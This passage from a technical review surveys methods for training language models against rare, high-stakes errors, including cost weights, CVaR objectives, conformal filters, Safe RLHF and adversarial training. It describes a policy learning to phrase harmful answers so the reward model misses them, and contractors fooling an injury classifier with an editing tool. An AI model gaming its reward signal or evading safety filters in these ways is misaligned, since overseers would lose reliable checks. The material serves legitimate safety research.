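The effect on diagnoses was smaller. A weighted score for correct classifications rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. Without the adjustment, the unweighted network's predictions did much worse on the weighted loss than those of the network trained with weights.

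Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two jobs that a loss function does. One is choosing, or turning the information a network has extracted from an image into a prediction. The other is learning, or finding what distinguishes one image from another. The 99-to-1 weights are right for choosing, but they weaken the reward for learning. Suppose one group of patients has a 20% risk of pneumonia and another has an 80% risk. Without weights, the best predictions are 20% and 80%, and a network that can't tell the groups apart has a much higher loss. With weights, the best predictions are 96.1% and 99.7%. A network can then predict close to 100% for everybody and do nearly as well, so gradient descent does little to train it to tell the groups apart.

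This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. The theory shows that weights flatten the loss over most of the probability range, though Autor and colleagues note that the weighted loss is steeper at extreme probabilities. A smaller effective sample could also explain some of the result. About 190 of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, and weighting them by 99 cuts the effective sample size from about 64,000 to roughly 3,500. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because it implies that unweighted training would do better even without the adjustment. That argument isn't decisive, because label weights also change the correct prediction, so unadjusted probabilities would do badly on the weighted loss whatever caused the difference in learning.

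The result also transfers only partly to preference comparisons. A comparison has two possible outcomes, whereas the X-ray network chose among 15 classes. In earlier work on yes-or-no diagnosis of pneumonia, three of the same researchers found statistically significant but small effects in the same direction. In addition, the experiment used label weights. Case weights leave the best prediction unchanged, so they don't weaken learning by pushing every prediction towards 100%. But they do reduce the effective sample size, and weights of 100,000 to 1 reduce it far more than weights of 99 to 1.

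### When the model cannot fit the truth

The argument for weighting is strongest when the model is too simple for the data. In *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) prove that Elkan's approach of moving the decision threshold is optimal with unlimited data if some choice of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities. If no choice does, moving the threshold is generally not enough, because the best parameters depend on the costs.

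Their example has two overlapping clouds of points, one wide and flat and the other tall and narrow. The ideal boundary between them is a curve, but the model can fit only a straight line. As the cost ratio changes, the best line rotates, and the best lines at the two extremes are perpendicular. Changing the threshold of a model trained without weights shifts its line but can't rotate it. The crude reward model above is the same kind of case, since it could only fit a compromise across prompts, and no adjustment after training could have added the missing information about which ones were critical.

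Dmochowski and colleagues then tested simple linear models on records of 1,000 loans from a German bank, where the cost of a mistake varied by applicant. Training without weights and then adjusting the threshold earned an average of 3.0 Deutsche Marks per applicant. Weighted log loss earned 19.8, and a smoothed version of the true cost, which is harder to optimise, earned 21.2. These averages are very imprecise, with standard errors between 12 and 18 marks, but both improvements were significant when the methods were compared applicant by applicant. On other datasets, weighting made little difference with only a few hundred examples and helped more with many thousands.

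Weights can still matter in preference learning, even though large language models are so flexible that they might seem not to need them. Dmochowski and colleagues explain why for neural networks in general. A flexible model needs a lot of data, and when high-stakes examples are rare, the effective sample size is close to the number of those examples, however many low-stakes ones there are. On 100 critical comparisons, a flexible model may simply memorise the labels. The model therefore has to be simple enough to learn from the rare cases, and a simple model has to make compromises, so weights matter.

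### Why weights fade in large networks

Weighting can also lose its effect when a network is able to memorise its training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. Networks trained with different weights gave individual images the same label as often as networks trained with the same weights but different random starting values.

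Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it no longer has to sacrifice one example for another. It can reduce the loss on all of them by making every gap larger. For a large gap d, the log loss is very nearly e^(−d), and a weight w turns this into

w × e^(−d) = e^(−(d − log w))

Multiplying the loss by w is therefore the same as subtracting log w from the gap. A weight of 100,000 subtracts 11.5, which gives a critical pair far more influence on training than a routine one when typical gaps are about 5, but makes hardly any difference when they reach 500.

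Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that when a straight boundary can separate the training data, a linear model converges to the boundary with the widest margin around the nearest examples, whatever the weights. The weights affect only how quickly the model converges, which is fastest when the heaviest weights fall on the examples nearest the boundary. The upper bound on the remaining distance from that boundary shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. If no straight boundary separates the data, the weights have a lasting influence on the examples that the model can't fit.

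Some common training choices preserve part of the effect of weighting. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, penalizing large network parameters did this by keeping the gaps from growing without limit, and stopping training early also worked. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Discarding examples from one class changed the results more reliably than giving that class a lower weight. But with a penalty or early stopping, a weight's effect depends on the strength of the penalty or the length of training, so a weight of 100,000 no longer means that an error is 100,000 times as bad.

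The fading probably matters less for preference learning than these results suggest. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the results took over 100 passes through the data to settle, but developers normally fine-tune BERT for only three or four. Recent experiments on preference data use one or two.

For networks that do train to a perfect fit, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, propose a different loss. It resembles the log loss for small or negative gaps, but for a large gap d it falls like 1/d^α, where α is a positive number the developer chooses. With α = 1, a critical pair with a weight of 100,000 needs a gap roughly 100,000 times as large as a routine pair's to reach the same weighted loss. Multiplying every gap by the same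 factor doesn't change that ratio, so the weights still have an effect as the gaps grow.

Wang and colleagues tested the loss on networks trained until they fitted every example. One task was to tell cats from dogs after training on ten times as many cats as dogs. The other was to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the smallest of four groups had only 33 training images. Both test sets were balanced. With weights that corrected for the imbalance, the new loss beat the weighted log loss on both tasks, by as much as 9 percentage points. Exaggerating the weights by raising them to the power of 1.5 or 2 improved the results further. When training stopped early, the new loss was still significantly better only on the cats and dogs, and after extensive tuning a competing method did about 2 points better on that task.

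These tests covered imbalances of ten or perhaps forty to one, and every rare example was an ordinary photograph. The new loss would also make Elkan's rule harder to apply in preference learning. Under the log loss, a reward gap is the log-odds that a judge prefers a response, which is what the rule requires. If the loss has a different tail, the gap no longer equals those log-odds, and a developer would have to recover the probabilities separately.

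### Weights learned from a trusted sample

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn the weights from a small set of trusted comparisons, called the target set, rather than from a list of costs. They train a reward model on a large, messy dataset and calculate how the loss on the target set would change if each training comparison counted slightly more or less. They adjust the weights accordingly and repeat.

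In the main test, the large dataset contained 155,577 comparisons from Chatbot Arena users, and the target set contained 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified people or correctness checks. Without weights, the reward model's loss on similar held-out comparisons was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin flip. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557. Driss and colleagues learned the weights on a model with half a billion parameters, and the same weights improved models with up to 7 billion. A simple formula that predicts a comparison's weight from its text worked about as well as learning each weight separately, so developers can apply it to new data.

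This is a clear success for case weights, but these weights reflect how useful a comparison is for the target set rather than how much harm an error would do. If a developer drew 6,796 target comparisons at random from the running example, the set would have a 51% chance of containing no critical comparisons. In that case, nothing in the target set would lead the procedure to give critical comparisons extra weight, and it might reduce their weight if they resembled nothing in the set.

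A developer could instead fill the target set with critical comparisons, and two of the results suggest this might work. When Driss and colleagues had a limited number of trusted comparisons, they did best by putting 250 in the target set and training on the rest, which beat training on all of them at every budget they tried. The target also doesn't have to be a log loss. In another experiment, they chose weights so that the reward model's average scores would put chatbots in the right order. The correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.54 to 0.63, while training directly on the ranking lowered it to 0.33. The target could in principle be a smooth approximation of expected harm, since the method needs a gradient. Nobody has yet reported such a test, and a target set of a few hundred dangerous cases would be easy to overfit.

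### When a rare case looks like a mistake

Other weighting schemes are designed to protect training from wrong labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a reliability w between 0 and 1 and assume that

probability of the observed label = w × P + (1 − w) × (1 − P)

where P is the policy's own probability for that label. At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5 the comparison has no influence, and at w = 0 training treats the label as reversed. The method keeps w at 1 for every comparison that the policy agrees with and lowers it when the policy strongly disagrees.

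This works well on average. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters after reversing 10% to 30% of the labels. They compared its responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. As the share of reversed labels rose, the win rate of ordinary DPO fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, while that of the new method went from 53.4% to 55.1%.

The method was much worse at identifying which labels were wrong. It lowered the weight of only about 30% of the reversed comparisons, and also of 11–13% of the correct ones. At most half of the comparisons it down-weighted had reversed labels. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable with one label per comparison. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even someone who knew the true reward gap d would have a 1/(1 + e^|d|) chance of misjudging whether it was reversed,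 which is 12% for a gap of 2.

For ordinary comparisons, losing some weight on a tenth of the correct labels does little harm. For critical ones it could do serious harm, because the method gives a label less weight the more strongly the policy contradicts it. If judges usually prefer confident answers and prefer caution only on a few dangerous questions, a policy that has learned the general pattern will contradict the correct labels on those questions. Model B, for example, contradicts 50 of its 100 critical labels. A loss of this kind would tend to reduce the weight of those 50, which are the only evidence that could correct the model. Luo and colleagues reversed labels at random when they tested the language model, so their experiment doesn't measure how often the method reduces the weight of a small group of unusual but correct labels.

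Turning the protection off for critical comparisons gives their wrong labels too much influence. With a weight of 100,000, one wrong label on a critical comparison pulls as hard on the model as 100,000 wrong labels on routine ones. A safer approach is to check labels that draw disagreement instead of discounting them. Two more judgements on each critical comparison would add 200 labels to the million in the running example. They would catch most mistakes by individual judges, but not a danger that all the judges overlook.

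## What changes when training targets the worst outcomes?

Cost weights require a developer to decide before training which comparisons matter most. Training on CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction alpha of cases, instead focuses on whichever cases currently have the highest losses. CVaR comes from finance, where an investor may care less about a portfolio's average return than about how much it loses on its worst days.

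### The formula and how to minimise it

Averaging over the worst 5% of cases looks awkward to optimise, because the worst 5% changes whenever the model does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, got around this for investment portfolios. Write L for the loss on a case, and (x)₊ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Then

CVaR = minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of (L − η)₊ ]

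Here η is a trial threshold. The best η is the value at risk, the loss that only a share α of cases exceed. For model B in the running example, with α at 0.1%, the bracket is 5,010 at η = 0, reaches its minimum of 5,001 at η = 1, and is 5,095 at η = 100. Averaging B's worst 1,000 cases directly (50 critical errors and 950 routine ones) also gives 5,001.

For a fixed η the bracket is an ordinary average, so ordinary training methods apply. Each step computes the losses on a batch of cases. Only cases with losses above η affect the model, and they count 1/α times as much as usual. Then η moves up if more than a share α of the batch exceeded it, and down if fewer did. Over many steps η settles near the value at risk while the model improves on the cases beyond it.

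A simpler method drops η and trains on the worst share α of each batch. Levy, Carmon and colleagues analysed it for convex losses between 0 and B in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020). A batch of n cases underestimates the true CVaR by at most a constant times B/√(αn). The number of gradient computations in their most efficient version grows as 1/α, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. At α = 0.1%, that is about a thousand times as many as in ordinary training. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) shows that ordinary stochastic gradient descent still converges when minimising a smoothed version of CVaR.

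None of this helps if the batch contains no bad cases, and a batch of a few hundred comparisons from the running example rarely includes a critical one.

### Guarding against a different mix of cases

CVaR also equals the highest average loss that reweighting the data can produce if no case's share grows by more than a factor of 1/α. The reweighting that produces this loss gives the worst cases the maximum weight until the weights add up to one, which is the same as averaging over the worst share α. Minimising CVaR is therefore a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a permitted set.

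In practice, α sets how large an increase in critical comparisons the training covers. In the running example, 1 in 10,000 comparisons is critical. An α of 5% covers any mix in which they become up to 20 times as common, or 1 in 500. An α of 0.1% covers mixes in which they reach 1 in 10. A developer who expected to sell the model to a pharmacy, where half the questions might be critical, would need an α of 0.02% or less.

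The same fact gives a tighter limit on best-of-N sampling than the earlier one. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as it was under the starting model, so its expected harm is at most that model's CVaR at level 1/N.

But reweighting only changes how much the existing cases count. If the training data contain no questions about a certain drug, no choice of α protects the people who ask about it.

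### When does CVaR add anything?

Suppose the loss is the harm of an error, with correct cases counted as zero. The two models then compare as follows.

| Worst share of cases | CVaR, model A | CVaR, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected harm) | 0.02 | 5.01 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 100.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 501 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5,001 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 100,000 |

CVaR compares the two models differently from expected harm only if α is small enough. At 5%, fewer than 5% of cases carry any loss under either model, so each model's CVaR is its expected harm multiplied by 20, and B is still about 250 times as bad as A. At 0.1%, B is about 5,000 times as bad.

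Even at 0.1%, CVaR ranks the models in the same order as expected harm, which already puts A first. The two measures disagree only when critical errors are less harmful. If each critical error did 100 units of harm, total harm would be 19,998 for A and 14,999 for B, so expected harm would favour B. CVaR at 0.1% would still favour A, with 1 for A and 5.95 for B. If 100 accurately expresses how bad a critical error is compared with a routine one, choosing A means accepting more total harm. The better argument for A is that critical errors may turn out to be more harmful, or critical questions more common, than the developer thinks.

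At an α of 0.001%, CVaR averages only the worst ten cases in a million, so a model with 10 critical errors and a model with 100 both score 100,000. At 0.1%, model A would still score 1 if it got every routine comparison wrong, so training only on a small tail does not prevent a model from becoming useless.

CVaR also can't account for stakes that the underlying loss ignores. Suppose a developer applies it to the ordinary log loss, and both models separate every pair by a gap of 2. At 5%, CVaR is 0.93 for A and 0.53 for B, so B looks better. At 1%, it is 2.13 for both, because the worst 1% of each model's cases are all errors and log loss penalizes a critical error the same as any other. Wrong labels make this worse, because if 2% of the labels are wrong and the model fits the rest well, the worst 1% of log losses may come entirely from wrong labels.

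### Fine-tuning on the worst responses

Researchers have mostly applied CVaR to the second stage of RLHF, where a low reward counts as the loss. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) samples a batch of responses from the policy, scores them, and updates the policy on the lowest-scoring share. That share starts as the full batch and shrinks gradually to α, because a policy trained only on failures from the start would have no good responses to learn from.

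The policy was given the opening of a text and rewarded for continuing it in a positive or non-toxic way. The table shows average scores on the most negative or toxic openings; higher scores are better.

| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Online comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
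| Toxic web text, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are several times the variation between training runs. The gains on film reviews are less certain because GPT-2's results had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 across three runs, and GPT-J was trained only once. The text also became slightly less fluent.

Chaudhary and colleagues' comparisons on film reviews use α values from 0.2 to 0.4, so they do not test rare disasters. The "tail" in their results consists of difficult openings, which a developer can find by sorting the prompts, rather than terrible responses to ordinary prompts.

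This method needs a separate policy for each value of α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single policy that takes α as an input, so that an operator can ask for more caution without retraining. They return to the formula with η and use a small network to predict the threshold for each prompt and each α. In every round, the algorithm draws prompts and values of α, generates several responses to each, and updates the policy and the threshold network together. They trained with α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested with the values in between.

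The clearest results come from training a 70-million-parameter language model to avoid harmful answers. A learned model of harm scores each response, with higher scores for safer ones, and the results are averages over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses.

| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
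| Risk-averse RLHF, trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, separate policy for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Targeting the tail clearly matters here, since the policy trained for the worst 90% does much worse on the worst 20%. The adjustable α matters less, because a policy trained once for the worst 10% comes within 0.1 of the risk-conditioned one in both columns, and the standard deviations are about 0.2. Caution lowered scores more on film reviews, where the policy trained for the worst 10% scored 0.79 on the worst 80% of responses and the risk-conditioned policy scored 0.90, but those scores varied by 0.2 or more between runs.

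Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing α. Their theorem about untried values of α applies only within the trained range, so a policy trained down to 0.1 has no guarantee at 0.001. Their objective takes the worst share of responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. This protects against a rare bad response to a common prompt, but a prompt that appears 1 time in 10,000 still gets only 1/10,000 of the weight.

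### Searching for bad outputs

Both methods learn from responses the policy happens to produce, so they learn less about a failure as it becomes rarer. If a policy gives a terrible answer once in a million responses, a batch of 1,000 responses has a 0.1% chance of containing one.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find these answers. Their method, RePULSe, aims the second model at the distribution

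target probability ∝ policy's probability × e^(−k × reward)

where k sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. This is the formula for the best RLHF policy with the sign of the reward reversed. Suppose a response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of −8, every other response has a reward of 0, and k is 1. The target gives that response a probability of 23%. The policy then trains in two ways at once: ordinary reinforcement learning raises its average reward, and a second term lowers the probability of whatever the search has found. The factor for the policy's own probability keeps the search on failures that the policy might actually produce.

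In a toy test, a small language model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words), so the total probability of a swear word could be calculated exactly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, that probability fell quickly and then levelled off. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

The larger tests used models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, answering 20,000 training prompts, some written to provoke bad answers. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 on a scale of roughly −7 to 7 for the smaller model, or below −7 on a scale of −10 to 10 for the larger one. RePULSe offered a better trade-off between average reward and bad responses, at least where bad responses were already rare. It did so with half as many policy updates, because the search used the other half of the samples. It also appeared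 to resist an automated attack that adds an optimised string to the prompt, though that test had only ten prompts.

The advantage depended on training the policy nearly to completion. When the KL penalty was lower and training was further from complete, methods that used the whole budget to train the policy did far better. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to work less well when the starting model is already good, because it then has few failures to learn from. This is a serious limitation for the models most people use. A capable search model would also be harmful itself, and someone could steal it.

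### A cut-off with a guarantee

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, filter a policy's responses without changing the policy. An automatic scorer rates each response for harm, and the system discards any response that scores above a cut-off. If no response passes, the system declines to answer. The cut-off is hard to set when the scorer's ratings don't match human judgements.

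They set it with a sample of prompts for which people have rated every candidate response. For each possible cut-off, they record the worst human rating among the responses that would pass, and they calculate the CVaR of those ratings across prompts. They add a margin for sampling error. The final cut-off is the most permissive one for which this total, and the total for every stricter cut-off, stays within the target. With a large enough sample,

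Pr(CVaR of human-rated harm on new prompts ≤ target) ≥ 1 − δ

This is a PAC guarantee for the tail instead of the average. It holds for any policy and any scorer, however poorly its scores match human judgments. A poor scorer makes the filter reject more acceptable responses, but doesn't make it unsafe.

In a test on 10,000 prompts, the method kept CVaR within the target on held-out prompts, and it needed fewer attempts per answer when the scorer agreed better with the ratings. However, the ratings came from a toxicity classifier rather than people, and the scorer was a deliberately biased copy of that classifier. The smallest tail tested was the worst 10% of outcomes.

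As with other PAC guarantees, the bound no longer applies if new prompts come from a different distribution. A weaker guarantee still holds because of the link with reweighting. If the CVaR over the worst 10% of prompts is within the target, average harm stays within the target even if some kinds of prompt become up to ten times as common.

Rare cases also make it harder for a sample to be "large enough". The test used 6,000 prompts to set its cut-offs. A sample of that size from the running example would probably contain no critical case, and the margin for error would then reflect only routine ones. Chen and colleagues also tried a more conservative margin that is valid for samples of any size. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, using it means assuming the maximum possible harm for the worst 1.75% of cases. Under this margin, learning anything about the worst 0.1% would take about 1.8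 million rated prompts.

### A separate model of cost

Another approach is to score safety and helpfulness separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked labellers to compare responses once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness, and to mark each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, while the harmfulness comparisons and safety marks train a cost model whose output is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Labellers agreed more often on the separate questions (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than on a single overall preference (62%).

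The goal they start from is a hard constraint:

maximise average reward, subject to cost ≤ 0 for every response

No amount of helpfulness can buy an unsafe response under this rule, and nobody has to say how many typos equal a wrong dose. But reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce a condition on every possible response. Dai and colleagues therefore replace it with

average cost + d ≤ 0

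where d is a safety margin. Training maximises reward minus λ times cost, and it raises λ when the average cost is too high and lowers λ when the policy meets the constraint. This worked better than any of seven fixed values of λ. After three rounds of training and deliberate attack, labellers judged 2.45% of responses harmful, down from 53.08%, and the policy was also more helpful.

Constraining the average cost instead gives up most of what made the hard constraint attractive. If nine responses have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of 40, the average is −0.5, and the policy passes because the nine safe responses offset the disastrous one. Averaging the positive part of the cost, (cost)₊, would prevent this by counting safe responses as zero.

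Successors to Safe RLHF have tightened its constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained policy meets the constraint, but still constrains only the average cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole cost distributions. They sort the costs of the trained policy and the starting policy from lowest to highest and reward the trained policy for having a lower cost at each position. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a CVaR version.

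With a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model rated 97% of the CVaR version's responses safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before training. The CVaR version had a safer tail than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and it was less helpful. Several of the other weightings improved the tail with little or no loss of helpfulness.

### Harm that the reward model does not recognise

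The main objection to tail objectives is that most of them control the tail of a learned score. Consider model B's 50 critical errors, in which the harmful response gets the higher score. Risk-averse fine-tuning updates the policy on low-scoring responses, so it may never touch the harmful ones, and a smaller α makes it even less likely to. RePULSe searches for low rewards and would pass over them too. A cost model that rates a wrong dose as safe lets it satisfy even the hard constraint. (Heavy-tailed reward error escapes for a similar reason, since the responses it overrates are at the other end of the scale.)

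Suppose a policy gives a million responses, of which 100 do 100,000 units of harm each and the rest do none. The reward model recognises 90 of the 100, and training eliminates those. Measured CVaR over the worst 0.1% of responses falls from 9,000 to zero, while true CVaR falls from 10,000 to 1,000. This tenfold improvement assumes that the policy replaces the 90 harmful responses with harmless ones. If it instead learns to phrase them so that the reward model doesn't recognise them, measured CVaR still falls to zero, but true CVaR stays at 10,000.

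The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe. That accuracy is respectable for guiding training, but far too low to certify that a policy is harmless 99.99% of the time.

Most of the experiments share this weakness because they measure success with the same kind of score that they optimise. Chittepu and colleagues are a useful exception, because they also tested their policies on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, with another company's language model as the judge. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9% and tied on the rest, with standard deviations of 7 or 8 points on the wins and losses. That is much less impressive than 97% against 93%. Harms that the cost model misses may not fully explain the weaker result, since the prompts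 changed along with the judge. Liu and colleagues also used an independent judge, which broadly confirmed their ranking of methods, though it would miss any harm that language models in general overlook.

The objection has less force against the conformal filter, because its guarantee concerns human ratings. The guarantee can hold even if the automatic scorer misses a kind of harm, as long as the raters recognize it and the sample contains enough of it. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar approach to evaluation, in which people would rate a set of responses to each prompt and the developer would average the worst ratings. Because people rate every response in the set, not just those a model has flagged, they can find harm in responses that the reward model scores highly. However, they would have to read about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

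## Can a system learn without making an irreversible mistake?

Cost weights and tail objectives still add up losses over many cases, which makes sense only if the system carries on after each one. It may not carry on after a catastrophe, an error so costly or irreversible that it must not happen even once. Suppose a system runs for a million steps, with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each. Its chance of getting through all of them is

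(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 37%

The average risk per step looks excellent throughout. For a 99% chance of survival, it would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

A system can be learning well by the usual measure, with its average regret falling, and still become almost certain to make an irreversible mistake. Standard guarantees, including the one for low-stakes decisions, let total regret grow like √T over T steps. Suppose a system's total risk of an irreversible mistake after T steps is 0.01 × √T. After 10,000 steps the total is 1, an average of 1 in 10,000 per step, and the chance that the system has made no irreversible mistake is 37%. After a million steps the average has fallen to 1 in 100,000, but the total is 10 and that chance is 0.005%.

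When the total risk is small, adding the individual risks gives almost the same survival chance as multiplying the individual chances of survival. For a total of 0.01, both give about 99%. It is a mistake to require only that the average risk become small, since the total can still be large.

### Why trial and error fails

Most learning methods find out what an action does by trying it. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example of why this can't be safe in general. In one environment, an agent earns 1 point a round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where no action ever earns anything. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be sure of avoiding the trap, because either action might lead there.

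Learning theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps (states an agent can't recover from), or that the environment resets after each attempt. Some define regret so that past disasters don't count, which means an agent stuck in a trap is judged only against the best it could still do from there. Kosoy points out that methods which keep exploring at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. If one of two actions is fatal and an agent picks between them at random in 1% of rounds, it has at least a 0.5% chance of taking the fatal action in each round, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

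Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem if the planner uses only average predictions. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves this with two environments in which an agent can cross directly to a goal or take a detour. Crossing always works in one environment and sometimes leaves the agent stuck forever in the other, but the average prediction is the same in both, so the planner behaves the same way in both and must lose time in at least one.

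Suppose crossing takes 20 steps, the detour takes 24, and an agent that gets stuck uses all 100 steps of the episode. In the dangerous environment, crossing fails 10% of the time, so it takes 28 steps on average. A planner that always crosses therefore averages 4 more steps there than the detour would take, and one that always takes the detour uses 4 more steps than crossing would in the safe environment. Under the paper's assumptions, a planner that considers the possible outcomes separately chooses correctly in both.

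### Learning from catastrophes that never happen

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a way for a system to learn about catastrophes without causing any. In his framework, called learning with catastrophes, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, the developer can consult an oracle, such as a quality-control analyst, who decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. After deployment there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

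Christiano measures performance by two numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. The benchmark is the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. No amount of reward can make up for a catastrophe, as with the hard constraint that Safe RLHF started from.

If the developer can consult the oracle without limit, a simple procedure called hardening works:

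1. Before each real episode, run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If a run ends in catastrophe, add its transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and start the search again.
3. When the search finds nothing, let the agent act.

The number of corrections a competent learner needs is at most the time it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus one for each episode. The obstacle is the search, because the number of possible environments grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible versions of a 50-token question.

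Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with a second AI system, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. The adversary earns +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, and the agent trains on each of the adversary's successes. Once the adversary has failed enough times in a row, the agent acts in the real world. The hope is that if a good adversary can't provoke a catastrophe, the real world won't either. Christiano saw serious problems with this method and didn't expect it to work on its own.

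The framework also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe no matter what the environment does. One reader objected that no such policy exists if environments can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes. For any disaster the oracle recognises, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. For example, a patient may die no matter how good the medical advice is. The developer therefore has to restrict the possible environments or have the oracle judge decisions as well as outcomes.

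Christiano's definition already points towards judging decisions, because a transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent decided very badly in response to plausible observations. This makes the oracle's job harder, because working out what the agent could have foreseen is more difficult than recognising a death. A powerful system's fatal action may also look harmless to a person, so Christiano suggests making the judge a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training.

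A rough idea of which inputs are dangerous would make them much easier to find. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, considers a learner that compares candidate policies in an exploration phase, where catastrophes do no harm because they happen only in simulation or in front of human reviewers. The learner samples inputs from a guess about which ones are dangerous, instead of waiting for dangerous inputs to turn up. The guess must contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives every input at least 1/a of its share of the true risk, for some known number a. The amount of exploration then depends on a rather than on how small a risk the developer will tolerate.

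With a = 10, critical comparisons would make up at least a tenth of the sample in the running example, instead of 1 in 10,000. According to the post, a guess this good may be very hard to find for every policy and input. The method also fails if the system can escape the simulation.

### An early attempt at adversarial training

Redwood Research's project on injuries in stories, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), used people as the adversary. The project's filter was a classifier that scored each one-sentence continuation of a story for injuries, and it faced three rounds of attacks. In the first, contractors wrote injuries that the filter missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower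 the injury score.

Training on these attacks roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to fool the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The test on ordinary text could not have revealed a modest improvement, because the classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries even before this training. Much of its reliability came from rejecting any continuation with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. This strict cut-off threw out a quarter of the harmless continuations without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories. Ziegler told Filan that he wouldn't expect such caution to preserve quality on a task that allows less freedom than storytelling.

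He also explained that the miss rate understates the danger on some prompts, because the system keeps drawing continuations until one passes. Suppose 95% of the continuations of a violent scene describe an injury. If the filter lets through 0.08% of those and 75% of the harmless ones, about 2% of the continuations it accepts describe an injury.

In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler wrote that the team had fallen well short of its aim and had at first described the results too positively. A colleague using the editing tool took about 40 minutes to find a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass. It had also learned very little from the attacks. It would have passed more than 99% of the held-out examples that contractors had made with the tool if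 the cut-off had been 50%.

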